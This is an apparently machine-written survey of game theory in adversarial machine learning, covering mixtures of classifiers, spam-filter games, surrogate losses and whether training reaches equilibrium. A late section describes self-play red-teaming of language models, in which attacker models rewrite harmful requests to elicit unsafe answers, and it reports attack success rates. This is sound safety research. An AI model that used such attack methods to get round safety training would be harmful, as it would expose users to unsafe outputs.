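|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% | 50% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% | 50% |
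| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% | 50% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% | 51.73% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% | 51.88% |

This failure counts against one training method and one kind of test. The equilibrium theorem is about the best mixture of networks from a given class, and it doesn't imply that combining a robust network with a defenceless one will work well.

### When can a mixture of two networks help?

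Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper gives an exact answer for two networks under the 0-1 loss. For each input, the attacker is in one of five positions. Some shift may fool both networks, different shifts may be needed to fool each, only the first may be vulnerable, only the second may be, or neither. Call the shares of the first four groups P₂, P₁, P₃ and P₄. If the learner draws the first network with probability w, the adversarial risk is

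P₁ · max(w, 1 − w) + P₂ + P₃ · w + P₄ · (1 − w).

This expression is linear in w except for a single bend at w = 1/2. Its minimum is therefore at 0, 1/2 or 1, so the learner should either always use the same network or choose between the two with a fair coin. The fair coin is strictly better than either network alone exactly when P₁ is larger than the difference between their adversarial risks.

The two-by-two game had its optimum at 2/3 rather than 1/2 because it offered the attacker only two complete attacks. An attacker who can choose between them separately for each input can do more damage, and the learner's best reply is then to randomize with equal probabilities.

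The condition shows why the 2020 method was so unlikely to work. The two ResNet-20 networks had adversarial risks of about 54% and 100%, a difference of 46 points. The mixture would help only if, on at least 84% of the inputs where the first network is vulnerable, no single shift fooled both networks. This is very unlikely, because shifts that fool one network usually fool others too.

For M networks with adversarial risks η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the risk η of any mixture satisfies

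min over k of η_k / k ≤ η ≤ η_M.

The upper bound implies that, for a single attempt, a mixture is never less robust than its least robust member, so mixing equally robust networks doesn't reduce robustness. The lower bound is reached when the attacker can fool only one of the k networks at a time. Choosing among them with equal probability then divides the risk by k. Tighter bounds can't be derived from the individual risks alone.

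### What larger mixtures gained and what they cost

Meunier and colleagues tested their alternating heuristic on CIFAR-10, with mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks and an attack radius of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was just over one percentage point higher than with ordinary adversarial training, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. They ran each set-up twice and reported the better run, so part of this small gain could be luck. They wrote that the experiments required too much computation for them to draw precise conclusions.

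Training a mixture of two, three or four networks took about 4, 8 or 12 times as long, respectively, as ordinary adversarial training. Each network needed its own 200 passes through the data, and each attack had to account for the whole mixture.

The gain did not reappear when Xie and colleagues ran the same method in 2023. They scored each mixture by its accuracy under two attacks combined:

| Accuracy under attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
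|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, one network | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| Pinot and colleagues, two networks | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| Meunier and colleagues, two to four networks | 47.3% | 23.7% to 24.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, two to four networks | 48.5% to 49.4% | 23.9% to 25.5% |

The paper's own method, FRAT, gained 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 with two networks and 1.8 with four. A training step took 0.72 seconds for one network, 1.50 for two and 3.19 for four, so the time per step grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks.

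These results also show how much a defence's score depends on the attack used to test it. The mixture from Pinot and colleagues scored 53.3% under one of the two attacks, higher than any other method, but 45.2% under the other. Xie and colleagues adapted standard attacks to mixtures but did not use the stronger attack from 2022, so even their combined scores may be too high for some of the mixtures.

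Dbouk and Shanbhag used a version of their stronger attack when they tested a new training method in 2023. The method, called BARRE, starts with an adversarially trained network and adds one network at a time. It trains each new network on attacks against the whole mixture, including the new member, so that no member ends up defenceless. They also tried the simplest alternative, adversarially training several networks separately and drawing one at random.

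| CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack | One network | Separately trained mixture | BARRE mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five networks | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, five networks | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, four networks | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

BARRE gained between 3.4 and 5.4 points over a single network, and accuracy on unaltered images also rose. Mixing separately trained networks already gained 2.7 to 3.8 points, so most of the improvement came from mixing itself. Using robust networks with somewhat different weaknesses seems to matter more than combining them cleverly.

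The gains from mixing are far below what the bound would allow. If five ResNet-20 networks each had an adversarial risk of 58% and their weaknesses never overlapped, an even mixture would have a risk of about 12%. The BARRE mixture had a risk of about 53%, mainly because some shifts fool several networks at once. This doesn't contradict the equilibrium theorem, which doesn't guarantee any minimum benefit from mixing. The experiments can't show whether training failed to find a much better mixture or whether even the best mixture of such networks would be only slightly better than this one.

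A mixture needs less computation per query than a conventional ensemble because it runs only one network each time, although the learner has to train and store all of them. A conventional ensemble runs every network on every query and averages their scores. With four networks of each type on CIFAR-10, the ensemble that Dbouk and Shanbhag used for comparison was within 0.1 points of BARRE in robustness but needed four times the computation per query. However, the ensemble is deterministic, so repeating a query doesn't help an attacker.

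### How much of the robustness comes from randomness?

A randomised defence may be robust for reasons that have little to do with its randomness. Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by fixing the random choices of three defences that add noise to the input, then attacking both the fixed and random versions.

Randomised smoothing was about equally robust whether the noise stayed fixed or changed between queries, once each vote used five or more noisy copies. Averaging over nearby points seems to provide the protection in both cases. The two versions of a second defence, which cleans up the noisy input using a model of what typical images look like, were also nearly identical in robustness.

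The third defence cleans the input with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and here randomness did appear to matter. Accuracy under attack was 88% with new noise each time and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and using three matched the fully random version. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the fixed version keeps most of the robustness, but a loss of 21 percentage points is large. The experiment doesn't show whether a small mixture was really enough or the attack just worked poorly against noise that kept changing.

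They advise designers to avoid randomness where possible, and otherwise to test a deterministic version too, because randomness makes weaknesses harder to find. The history of the two-network mixture supports testing a deterministic version. But replacing the noise in randomised smoothing with a fixed pattern can remove its mathematical guarantee that no shift below a certain size changes the vote. The guarantee depends on noise that the attacker can't predict, so it no longer holds if the attacker knows the pattern.

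Noise can also give a guarantee without a vote. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to the input and classifies the result once. If the attacker moves the input by a straight-line distance of at most d, the probability of a correct answer falls by at most 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. When d = σ, the drop is at most about 0.38, so an input that was classified correctly 90% of the time is still classified correctly at least 51% of the time.

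On CIFAR-10, their models were over 0.82 accurate on unaltered images and had a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 against moves of up to 0.5. The guarantee covers every attack within that distance, including untried ones, whereas a better attack could lower any of the accuracies measured for mixtures of networks. But the guarantee applies to each query separately, so an attacker who can keep resubmitting an input may still succeed.

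## What changes when the attacker's gain is not the learner's loss?

If the attacker is not trying to maximise the learner's loss, the order of play can matter even when both sides randomise, and the learner may do better by moving first than by moving second. Neither is possible in a zero-sum game with a mixed equilibrium. Dropping the zero-sum assumption can also make equilibria easier to guarantee. For example, a non-zero-sum game between a linear spam filter and a spammer has a pure Nash equilibrium under fairly ordinary conditions, although no comparable theorem covers the weights of a deep network.

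The goals of spammers and fraudsters are seldom the exact opposite of the learner's. A fraudster wants money from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam and block almost no legitimate mail. Blocking a legitimate newsletter may be the provider's worst mistake, but it earns the fraudster nothing.

### A game in which it pays to commit

Suppose an email provider chooses between a standard filter and one with extra checks, while a spammer chooses between fraud and plain adverts. Under the standard filter, fraud costs the provider 6 and earns the spammer 6. The extra checks stop a third of the fraud, but they also block legitimate mail worth 3 to the provider. Adverts get past both filters, cost the provider 1 and earn the spammer 5 from people who buy something. Each cell gives the provider's loss, then the spammer's gain.

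| | Fraud | Adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard filter | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Extra checks | 7, 4 | 4, 5 |

The standard filter gives the provider the lower loss in both columns, so the provider uses it in every Nash equilibrium, mixed or pure. The spammer's best reply to that filter is fraud, and the provider loses 6.

If the provider instead commits to the extra checks, fraud earns only 4, the spammer switches to adverts, and the provider loses 4. The provider can do better by checking each message with probability p. Fraud then earns 6 − 2p, which is less than the 5 earned from adverts once p exceeds 1/2. The provider's loss against adverts is 1 + 3p, so setting p just above 1/2 reduces that loss to just over 2.5.

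Waiting for the spammer to move doesn't help the provider, because it would reply to either campaign with the standard filter. The spammer would therefore choose fraud, and the provider would lose 6. The advice to retrain faster than attackers adapt thus depends on the game being zero-sum. Here the provider needs a commitment it can't easily undo, because once the spammer has switched to adverts, the provider would save money by dropping the checks.

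A provider that wrongly treats the game as zero-sum also loses 6, because it expects fraud whatever it does, sees no benefit in the checks and chooses the standard filter. But deterrence is also risky, because a provider that checks half the messages loses 6.5 if the spammer commits fraud anyway.

Whether the provider has a best commitment also depends on how the spammer breaks ties. At p = 1/2 the spammer is indifferent between adverts and fraud, but the provider loses 2.5 from adverts and 6.5 from fraud. If the provider assumes the spammer will pick fraud when indifferent, it can get its loss as close to 2.5 as it likes but never reach it, so it has no best commitment.

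### A spam filter with two cost functions

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, gave each player its own cost and let both move at once. The learner chooses the weights w of a linear classifier. The opponent, which stands for all senders of mail, honest or not, changes each training message from x to x′. In the logistic version, message i gets the score sᵢ = w · x′ᵢ, and its label yᵢ is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. With n equally important messages, the costs are

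learner: (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + (ρ/2) ‖w‖²

senders: (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(sᵢ)) + (σ/2n) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The senders want low scores whatever the label, because a high score gets a message blocked. This puts them in conflict with the learner over spam, but for legitimate mail the two loss terms are identical, so both sides want the message delivered. The senders face a penalty that grows with the distance they move a message, instead of an attack radius, and σ sets how steep the penalty is.

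When the attacker and the learner have separate costs, each can minimise a convex function. Each side has a single best reply, and by a standard theorem a pure Nash equilibrium then exists. In the zero-sum version, the attacker would have to minimise the negative of the learner's loss, which isn't convex.

In a zero-sum game, the learner's half of any equilibrium guarantees the value of the game. In a game like this one, though, the learner might play its half of one equilibrium while the senders play their half of another, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Because the existence of an equilibrium doesn't rule this out, Brückner and colleagues also looked for conditions that make the equilibrium unique.

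| Condition | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Both losses are convex and twice differentiable in the score | Excludes the 0-1 loss and losses with corners |
| Both penalties are strongly convex | Little in practice, since squared weights and squared distances qualify |
| Both strategy sets are convex and compact | Excludes features that are simply present or absent, unless fractions are allowed |
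| Both losses have the same curvature at every score | Ties the two players' aims together |
| The penalties are strong enough in combination | Makes the learner keep its weights small if altering mail is cheap |
| Both sides weight messages equally, or the cost of altering a message is independent of the others | Excludes some costs shared across a campaign |

The first three conditions guarantee an equilibrium, and all six make it unique. Brückner and colleagues call the equal-curvature condition a crucial restriction. For the logistic costs above, the condition on the penalties holds whenever ρσ ≥ 1.

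These conditions replaced a theorem with a faulty proof in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009). The proof wrongly assumed that if every eigenvalue of two matrices has a positive real part, the same is true of their sum. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1) each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 12 and −8.

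These convexity conditions, like those in Sion's theorem, exclude deep networks. The result for spam filters could still apply to a network's last layer if the earlier layers stayed fixed and the attacker could move the features freely within a convex set, but an attacker who alters pixels can't move the features that freely.

### What the equilibrium filters achieved

Brückner and colleagues tested the filters on four collections of email, the largest with 169,612 messages. They trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages at a time and scored each filter by its F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags. They first simulated senders who play their equilibrium strategy.

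| Collection | Ordinary, unaltered mail | Equilibrium, unaltered mail | Ordinary, altered mail | Equilibrium, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The equilibrium filter (here the logistic version) did better on altered mail and slightly worse on unaltered mail. This is expected when the simulated senders follow the same model as the filter. The senders in this model also barely change legitimate mail. In the email provider's collection, they added 22.5 words to the average spam message and removed 31.2, but made fewer than two changes to the average legitimate message.

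The test on later real mail is more informative. Brückner and colleagues split each collection's test messages into 20 consecutive periods and compared the filters in each. The equilibrium filter was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 of the 80 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Compared with a filter designed for a worst-case spammer who may delete up to 25 words per message, it was better in 57 and worse in 5. But these two filters also allowed for different kinds of change, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of dropping the zero-sum assumption.

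Training took up to 150 times as long as for an ordinary filter, and the advantage shrank as the training set grew. The model also assumes that each side knows the other's costs. Brückner and colleagues found σ hard to estimate without labelled mail from the period in which the filter would be used.

### What the learner gains by committing

The year before, Brückner and Scheffer had used the same costs in a sequential game, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011). The learner publishes its filter, and the senders then choose their reply. The learner only has to assume that the senders minimise their own cost. It no longer has to assume that the equilibrium is unique, that the senders know nothing about the filter or that they can work out an equilibrium.

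The benefit of committing first is easiest to see when the senders' loss is the score itself. Their best reply shifts every message by −w/σ, which lowers its score by ‖w‖²/σ. Doubling the weights doubles the gap between the scores of two given messages but quadruples this drop. In the simultaneous game, the learner takes the altered messages as given and ignores how its weights affect them. A learner who commits first takes this effect into account, which gives it an extra reason to keep the weights small.

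If several replies are equally good for the senders, Brückner and Scheffer assume the senders choose the one that is worst for the learner. Their main theorem doesn't need this assumption, because squared distance makes the best reply unique in the feature space, and the filter gives the same score to any two emails with the same features. The theorem assumes that the senders can reach every point of that space and that their loss is convex and differentiable.

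Finding the best filter is harder than in the simultaneous game, because the learner's problem contains the senders' problem and generally isn't convex. Standard software may find only a local optimum.

Brückner and Scheffer compared their sequential filters with ordinary logistic regression and with the 2009 simultaneous-game filter on the same four collections. The table gives each sequential filter's significant wins and losses across 80 comparisons.

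| Senders' loss in the sequential game | Against ordinary logistic regression | Against the simultaneous-game filter |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 57 wins, 5 losses | 16 wins, 14 losses |
| Linear | 48 wins, 6 losses | 17 wins, 33 losses |
| Worst case (zero-sum) | 29 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 57 losses |

With logistic senders, the order of play made no clear difference. The choice of payoff mattered much more, since the worst-case version almost never beat the simultaneous-game filter. But the test couldn't measure the main benefit of committing, which is that the filter influences what spammers do, because the senders of the recorded mail had never seen any of these filters.

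Chivukula, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries*, apply a non-zero-sum game to a deep network, with the attacker as leader and the network retraining in response. They search randomly for good attacks and call the point where the attacker's payoff stops rising a Nash equilibrium. But a search that stops improving doesn't prove that neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

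### Should adversarial training be zero-sum?

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Their attacker does aim to make the learner err, but a problem arises when both sides replace the 0-1 loss with the same surrogate.

The learner can safely minimize cross-entropy in place of the error rate. When a network misclassifies an example, it gives the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2. A low cross-entropy therefore means few errors. But a high cross-entropy does not necessarily mean an error, so the attacker can raise it without causing one.

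Suppose an attacker can choose between two shifts against a network with ten labels. After shift A, the network gives the true label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the others 0.10 each, so its answer is right and the cross-entropy is about 2.21. After shift B, the true label gets 0.49 and one wrong label gets 0.51, so the answer is wrong but the cross-entropy is only about 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A, although only B causes an error.

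Robey and colleagues therefore let the attacker maximise the margin loss while the learner minimises cross-entropy. For each wrong label, the attacker looks for the shift that raises that label's score furthest above the true label's, then keeps the shift with the largest gap. This relies only on the valid half of Gao and colleagues' margin-loss argument, which is that a shift that maximises the margin loss causes an error if any allowed shift does.

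The change matters only with three or more labels. With two labels, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^m), where m is the margin loss. This increases with m, so the same shift maximises both.

If the attacker finds the true maximum, the cross-entropy version of adversarial risk still puts an upper limit on the error rate, so Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the usual surrogate game voids all guarantees. Their version gives a tighter limit because it evaluates cross-entropy at one particular shift instead of the worst one.

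The proof that a best network exists no longer applies, because it relied on the worst-case loss changing continuously with the weights. In the new game, two shifts can have the same margin but different cross-entropies, so a tiny change to the weights can switch the attacker from one to the other and make the learner's loss jump. With bounded weights, a best network still exists if the attacker breaks ties in the learner's favor, but may not otherwise.

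### Does the change prevent robust overfitting?

In adversarial training, accuracy under attack on new images often peaks partway through training and then falls, a problem called robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an attack radius of 8/255. They tested both the version of each network that did best on held-out images and the final version. Each figure below is the lowest accuracy across their five attacks.

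| Training method | Best version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, 10-step attack | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10-step attack | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10-step attack | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| Non-zero-sum, 10-step attack | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| Non-zero-sum, 20-step attack | 45.27% | 45.25% |

TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training. The non-zero-sum method almost eliminated the decline. A learner that already stops training at the right moment gains much less from the method, because the best versions are within two points of each other.

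The experiment doesn't prove that the shared surrogate causes robust overfitting. The new attack runs nine searches per image, one for each wrong label, so the networks also trained against a more thorough attacker. A standard attack with nine times the computation would have been a useful comparison.

The case for the margin loss is stronger when testing a finished network. On nine robust networks from other groups, the attack's results were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, and it used fewer steps and no restarts.

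### Which game do language models play?

Similar choices now arise in training language models to refuse harmful requests. The attacker writes prompts, the defender answers them, and a third model judges the result. A language model already samples its answers, so a mixed-strategy equilibrium is less of an obstacle here than for image classifiers.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a zero-sum game. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker moves first by rewriting a harmful or harmless request, and the defender sees the new prompt and replies. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request.

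Their theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to every prompt is safe, according to the judge. In the proof, the defender can always refuse, which by assumption earns 0, so its equilibrium payoff is at least 0. If some prompt led to an answer worth less than 0, the attacker would do better by always sending that prompt.

The theorem doesn't establish that training reaches such an equilibrium. If prompts and answers have a maximum length, the game is finite and has a mixed equilibrium over all possible policies. But the two roles share one set of weights, so neither can change its strategy while the other's stays fixed. The theorem also leaves out the rewards that training adds for correct formatting and for keeping the meaning of the original request.

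The trained models became safer, but some attacks still succeeded. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks, lowered it only to 50.5%. The success rate of an attacker that plans over several turns of conversation fell less, from 76% to 66%.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum payoff makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker could win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a safe alternative. In their game, AdvGame, the attacker instead wins when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The attacker and defender are separate models that update at the same time, but in each round the defender receives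 the prompt before answering.

Paulus and colleagues claim a unique Nash equilibrium for tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every possible text, when each player is penalized for straying from its original model. They reason that the defender's best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. But the defender sees only the prompt, and the same ambiguous prompt might come from a harmful or a harmless request. The best answer then depends on how often the attacker uses that prompt for each kind of request. With finitely many texts, an equilibrium still exists because each payoff is concave in the player's own policy, but this concavity doesn't prove that the equilibrium is unique. The concavity also doesn't carry over to the weights of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Paulus and colleagues trained.

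They report that the defender became more useful and harder to attack, with state-of-the-art results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The trained attacker also worked against other models.

A sequential game can also test preference models, which guide the training of language models by predicting which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026), one language model, the leader, writes an answer, and another, the follower, sees it and writes an alternative. The follower tries to maximise the disagreement among several preference models about which answer is better, and the leader tries to minimise it. The game is zero-sum, but its purpose is to find comparisons that people should label.

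The follower sees the leader's actual answer, not just the probabilities, so the leader gains nothing by randomising unless the game also penalises departures from a reference model. Formenti and colleagues prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists for finite sets of prompts and answers, that it is unique if both players face such a penalty, and that their algorithm converges to it for tabular policies. The version that trains language models is an analogue of that algorithm and lacks that guarantee. In small experiments with an artificial judge in place of people, this version found more comparisons that the preference models got wrong.

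## Does training reach the equilibrium?

No theorem guarantees that adversarial training finds the best network, even when that network exists. Training takes small steps from a random start, using attacks that may not be the worst ones. If the loss is smooth and the attacks are nearly exact, training approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer help much, but that point may be far from the best network. If the learner instead fits each attack completely before seeing the next, the two sides can cycle forever, even in a game with a pure Nash equilibrium.

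### One round of adversarial training

In each round of training, the learner attacks a small batch of examples, holds the resulting shifts fixed, and computes the average gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (Cevher, 2023, *Mathematics of Data*). It then moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite to the gradient.

The leader in a Stackelberg game compares all networks, each against its exact worst attack. The learner in training considers only networks close to the current one, and its attack may miss the worst shift. It also treats the shift as fixed when updating the weights, even though a real attacker would adapt to the new ones.

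The last difference looks the most serious, but a theorem that Danskin published in the 1960s shows that it is often harmless. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one example (x, y), and S(θ) for the set of shifts that attain it. Suppose the loss has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with both θ and the shift. If the weights move in a direction d, then φ changes at the rate

max over δ in S(θ) of d · ∇L(θ, x + δ, y),

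where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Each worst shift has its own rate of change, and the attacker gets the highest of them.

If there is only one worst shift, the gradient of φ is the gradient of the loss at that shift. The worst shift changes as the weights change, but because it was already optimal, the change in the shift has almost no effect on the loss. So for a small enough step, a learner who holds the attack fixed moves in the same direction as a leader who foresees the attacker's reply.

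### When one worst-case input is not enough

Mądry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that a nonzero gradient at any worst shift gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false when several shifts tie for worst. A step based on one of them can raise the worst-case loss, however small the step.

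The window game has such a tie. When the window is centred on c = 0, both ends of the attacker's range are equally bad, and the worst-case margin loss is 0.4. This is the minimum, so moving the window in either direction cannot help. If the attack returns the right-hand end, the learner moves the window right by some step η. The attacker then switches to the left-hand end, and the loss rises to 0.4 + η.

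With two weights, the learner's step can raise the worst-case loss even when another direction would lower it. Suppose two shifts tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of the loss at these shifts are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step against the first gradient lowers the loss at the first shift at a rate of 5 but raises it at the second at a rate of 1, so the worst-case loss goes up. Lowering only the second weight would reduce both losses.

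Latorre and colleagues proposed DDi, a method that finds several bad shifts and combines their gradients. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi looks for the best weighted average of these gradients. In the example, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give an average of (0, 1), and a step against it lowers both losses equally.

Near-ties seem to be common in practice. In a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues, Cevher showed that attacks on the same image from different starting points ended at clearly different shifts with similar losses. Near-ties can cause the same trouble as exact ties if a step is large enough to change which shift is worst.

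The experimental evidence for DDi is mixed. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than the standard method early in training, and was more stable, for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (layers that rescale a network's internal values). The standard method did better with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they write that current theory can't explain why. Cevher remarks that the lack of a true descent direction doesn't seem to matter in practice.

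A theorem by Jin and colleagues suggests one reason. Suppose that each round's attack comes within τ of the worst possible loss, and that the learner uses only the gradient at that one shift. Over T rounds, with steps proportional to 1/√T, the expected squared gradient of a smoothed version of φ at a randomly chosen round is at most

C/√T + 4ℓτ,

where C is a constant and ℓ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. Some steps may go uphill, but they shrink as T grows. In the window game, a learner with a fixed step η who starts at the best window moves back and forth between 0 and η, so a smaller step means a smaller error.

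The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous, and ordinary attacks can't guarantee a small τ. Mądry and colleagues accepted that their attack might find only a local maximum, but argued that the gradient there is still useful against an attacker confined to a region where no other shift is worse. Training this way makes the network more robust to the attacks found during training, which may not include the worst ones. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accordingly calls adversarial training a heuristic that has generally worked well.

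*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a weak attack can also stop training, because the gradient at a suboptimal shift may be zero. The hinge loss, for example, is zero once the score favours the true label by at least 1. If the attack stops there, the learner has no gradient to train on, even if another shift would cause an error.

### What happens when the learner fits each attack completely

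*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) analyses training in which, each round, the attacker finds the most damaging attack on the latest classifier and the learner then finds the best classifier for the attacked data.

The label y is 1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w · x. Feature i has mean yμᵢ, and the features are independent given the label. The loss is the hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², a penalty on large weights. The attacker can change each feature by at most ε. A feature is robust if |μᵢ| > ε, so that no allowed attack can remove the difference between the two classes' means. Otherwise it is non-robust.

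As in the linear game of Bose and colleagues, one worst attack shifts every feature by the full ε against its weight.

Suppose a non-robust feature averages μ = 0.01 for positive inputs, and the attack can shift it by ε = 0.02. If the feature's weight is positive, the attack lowers that average to −0.01. The learner fits this data and makes the weight negative. The next attack raises the average to 0.03, and the weight becomes positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that a non-robust feature's weight can't be positive two rounds in a row, or negative two rounds in a row.

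Balcan and colleagues study data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak features whose averages are less than half of ε. They show that if the weak features have bounded variance, and there are enough of them and λ is large enough, the swings in the weights don't shrink to nothing and the classifier never converges.

### The equilibrium that training misses

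The same game has a pure Nash equilibrium. The attacker moves each robust feature by the full ε towards the other class, but moves each non-robust feature by exactly its average, so that it averages zero in both classes. The learner then gives the non-robust features no weight. Since they don't affect the score, the attacker would gain nothing by moving them differently.

Balcan and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which puts zero weight on all non-robust features. Sion's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the loss to be quasiconcave in the attacker's shift, and the hinge loss is convex in it.

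Alternating best responses don't stay at this equilibrium even if they start there. The formula for the worst attack leaves features with zero weight unchanged, so those features still differ between the classes, and the learner can use them again in the next round.

This attack, like the one in the bell-curve example, moves inputs even where it causes no damage. Pinot and colleagues' penalised attacker would leave those inputs alone, so their non-robust features would keep their original averages and the learner would have a reason to use those features. The existence result of Balcan and colleagues therefore doesn't contradict the earlier non-existence theorem.

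A leader can find the equilibrium classifier without any alternation. Substituting the formula for the worst attack into the loss gives

E[ max(0, 1 − y(w · x) + ε Σ|wᵢ|) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

which the learner can minimise directly. One unit of weight on feature i adds |μᵢ| to the true label's score on average, if the weight has the right sign, but the attacker takes away ε. Weight on a non-robust feature therefore doesn't pay. Balcan and colleagues call this method optimal adversarial training and prove that it puts zero weight on every non-robust feature.

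They compared the two methods on artificial data and on MNIST images of zeros and ones. The artificial data had 2,000 features. One feature matched the label 70% of the time, and the others had a mean and standard deviation of 0.01. The attack radius for this data was 0.02.

| | Alternating best responses | Optimal adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, ordinary accuracy | 100% | 70% |
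| Artificial data, adversarial accuracy | 0% | 70% |
| MNIST, radius 64/255, adversarial accuracy at round 10 | about 20% | about 80% |
| MNIST, radius 96/255, adversarial accuracy | 0% | about 50% |

On the artificial data, the alternating learner combined many weak features into a classifier that was perfect without an attack but that the attacker could always defeat. The other learner relied on the robust feature, so its accuracy was 70% with or without an attack. On MNIST, the alternating learner's weights changed by about 0.3 per round, almost three times as much as the other learner's.

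The alternating learner on MNIST took five gradient steps per attack. When Balcan and colleagues reduced this to one, its adversarial accuracy was similar to that of optimal adversarial training. With two steps, accuracy was about 10 points lower, and with three, almost 20. This result is reassuring about ordinary adversarial training, which takes one step per attack. With small steps, a non-robust feature's weight tends to fall when it is positive and rise when it is negative, so it stays near zero, much as the window stays near its best position.

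### What counts as a solution nearby

Deep networks have no such formula for the worst attack, and gradients describe only the effect of small changes. Researchers have therefore defined local versions of both equilibria.

In a local Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by making a small change alone. Jin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for a sequential game and propose the local min-max point instead. At such a point, no nearby attack is better, and for every nearby network the attacker has a nearby reply that keeps the loss at least as high. The attacker may need to move farther than the learner did, but that distance must shrink to zero as the learner's move does.

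Their example is the payoff

f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y²,

where the learner picks x to make f small and the attacker picks y to make it large. Consider the point (0, 0). If y stays at 0, the payoff is −x², and the learner gains by moving in either direction. The point is therefore not a local Nash equilibrium, and no other point is either, since f always curves downward in x. But if the attacker responds to x with its best reply, y = 2.5x, the payoff becomes 5.25x². The learner then loses by moving, so (0, 0) is a local min-max point.

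The second derivatives show the difference. With the attack held fixed, f has a curvature of −2 in x. The attacker's adjustment adds 12.5, for a total of 10.5. A local Nash equilibrium requires the curvature with the attack held fixed to be nonnegative, whereas a local min-max point where f curves downward in y requires the total to be nonnegative.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff independently proposed a similar idea, the differential Stackelberg equilibrium. According to Jin and colleagues, its definition implicitly assumes that the payoff curves strictly downward in the attacker's choice. The attacker's best nearby reply is then unique and changes smoothly with the learner's choice. Under this assumption, a differential Stackelberg equilibrium is the same as a local min-max point with strictly positive total curvature, as in the example.

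The example also shows why the players' relative speed matters. Suppose both players follow their gradients in very small steps. If they move equally fast, they circle (0, 0) forever. If the attacker is faster, they converge to it, and if the learner is faster, they move away. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the attacker's relative speed grows without limit, the stable end points of play are the local min-max points, apart from degenerate cases. This is a reason to run a thorough attack before each change to the weights.

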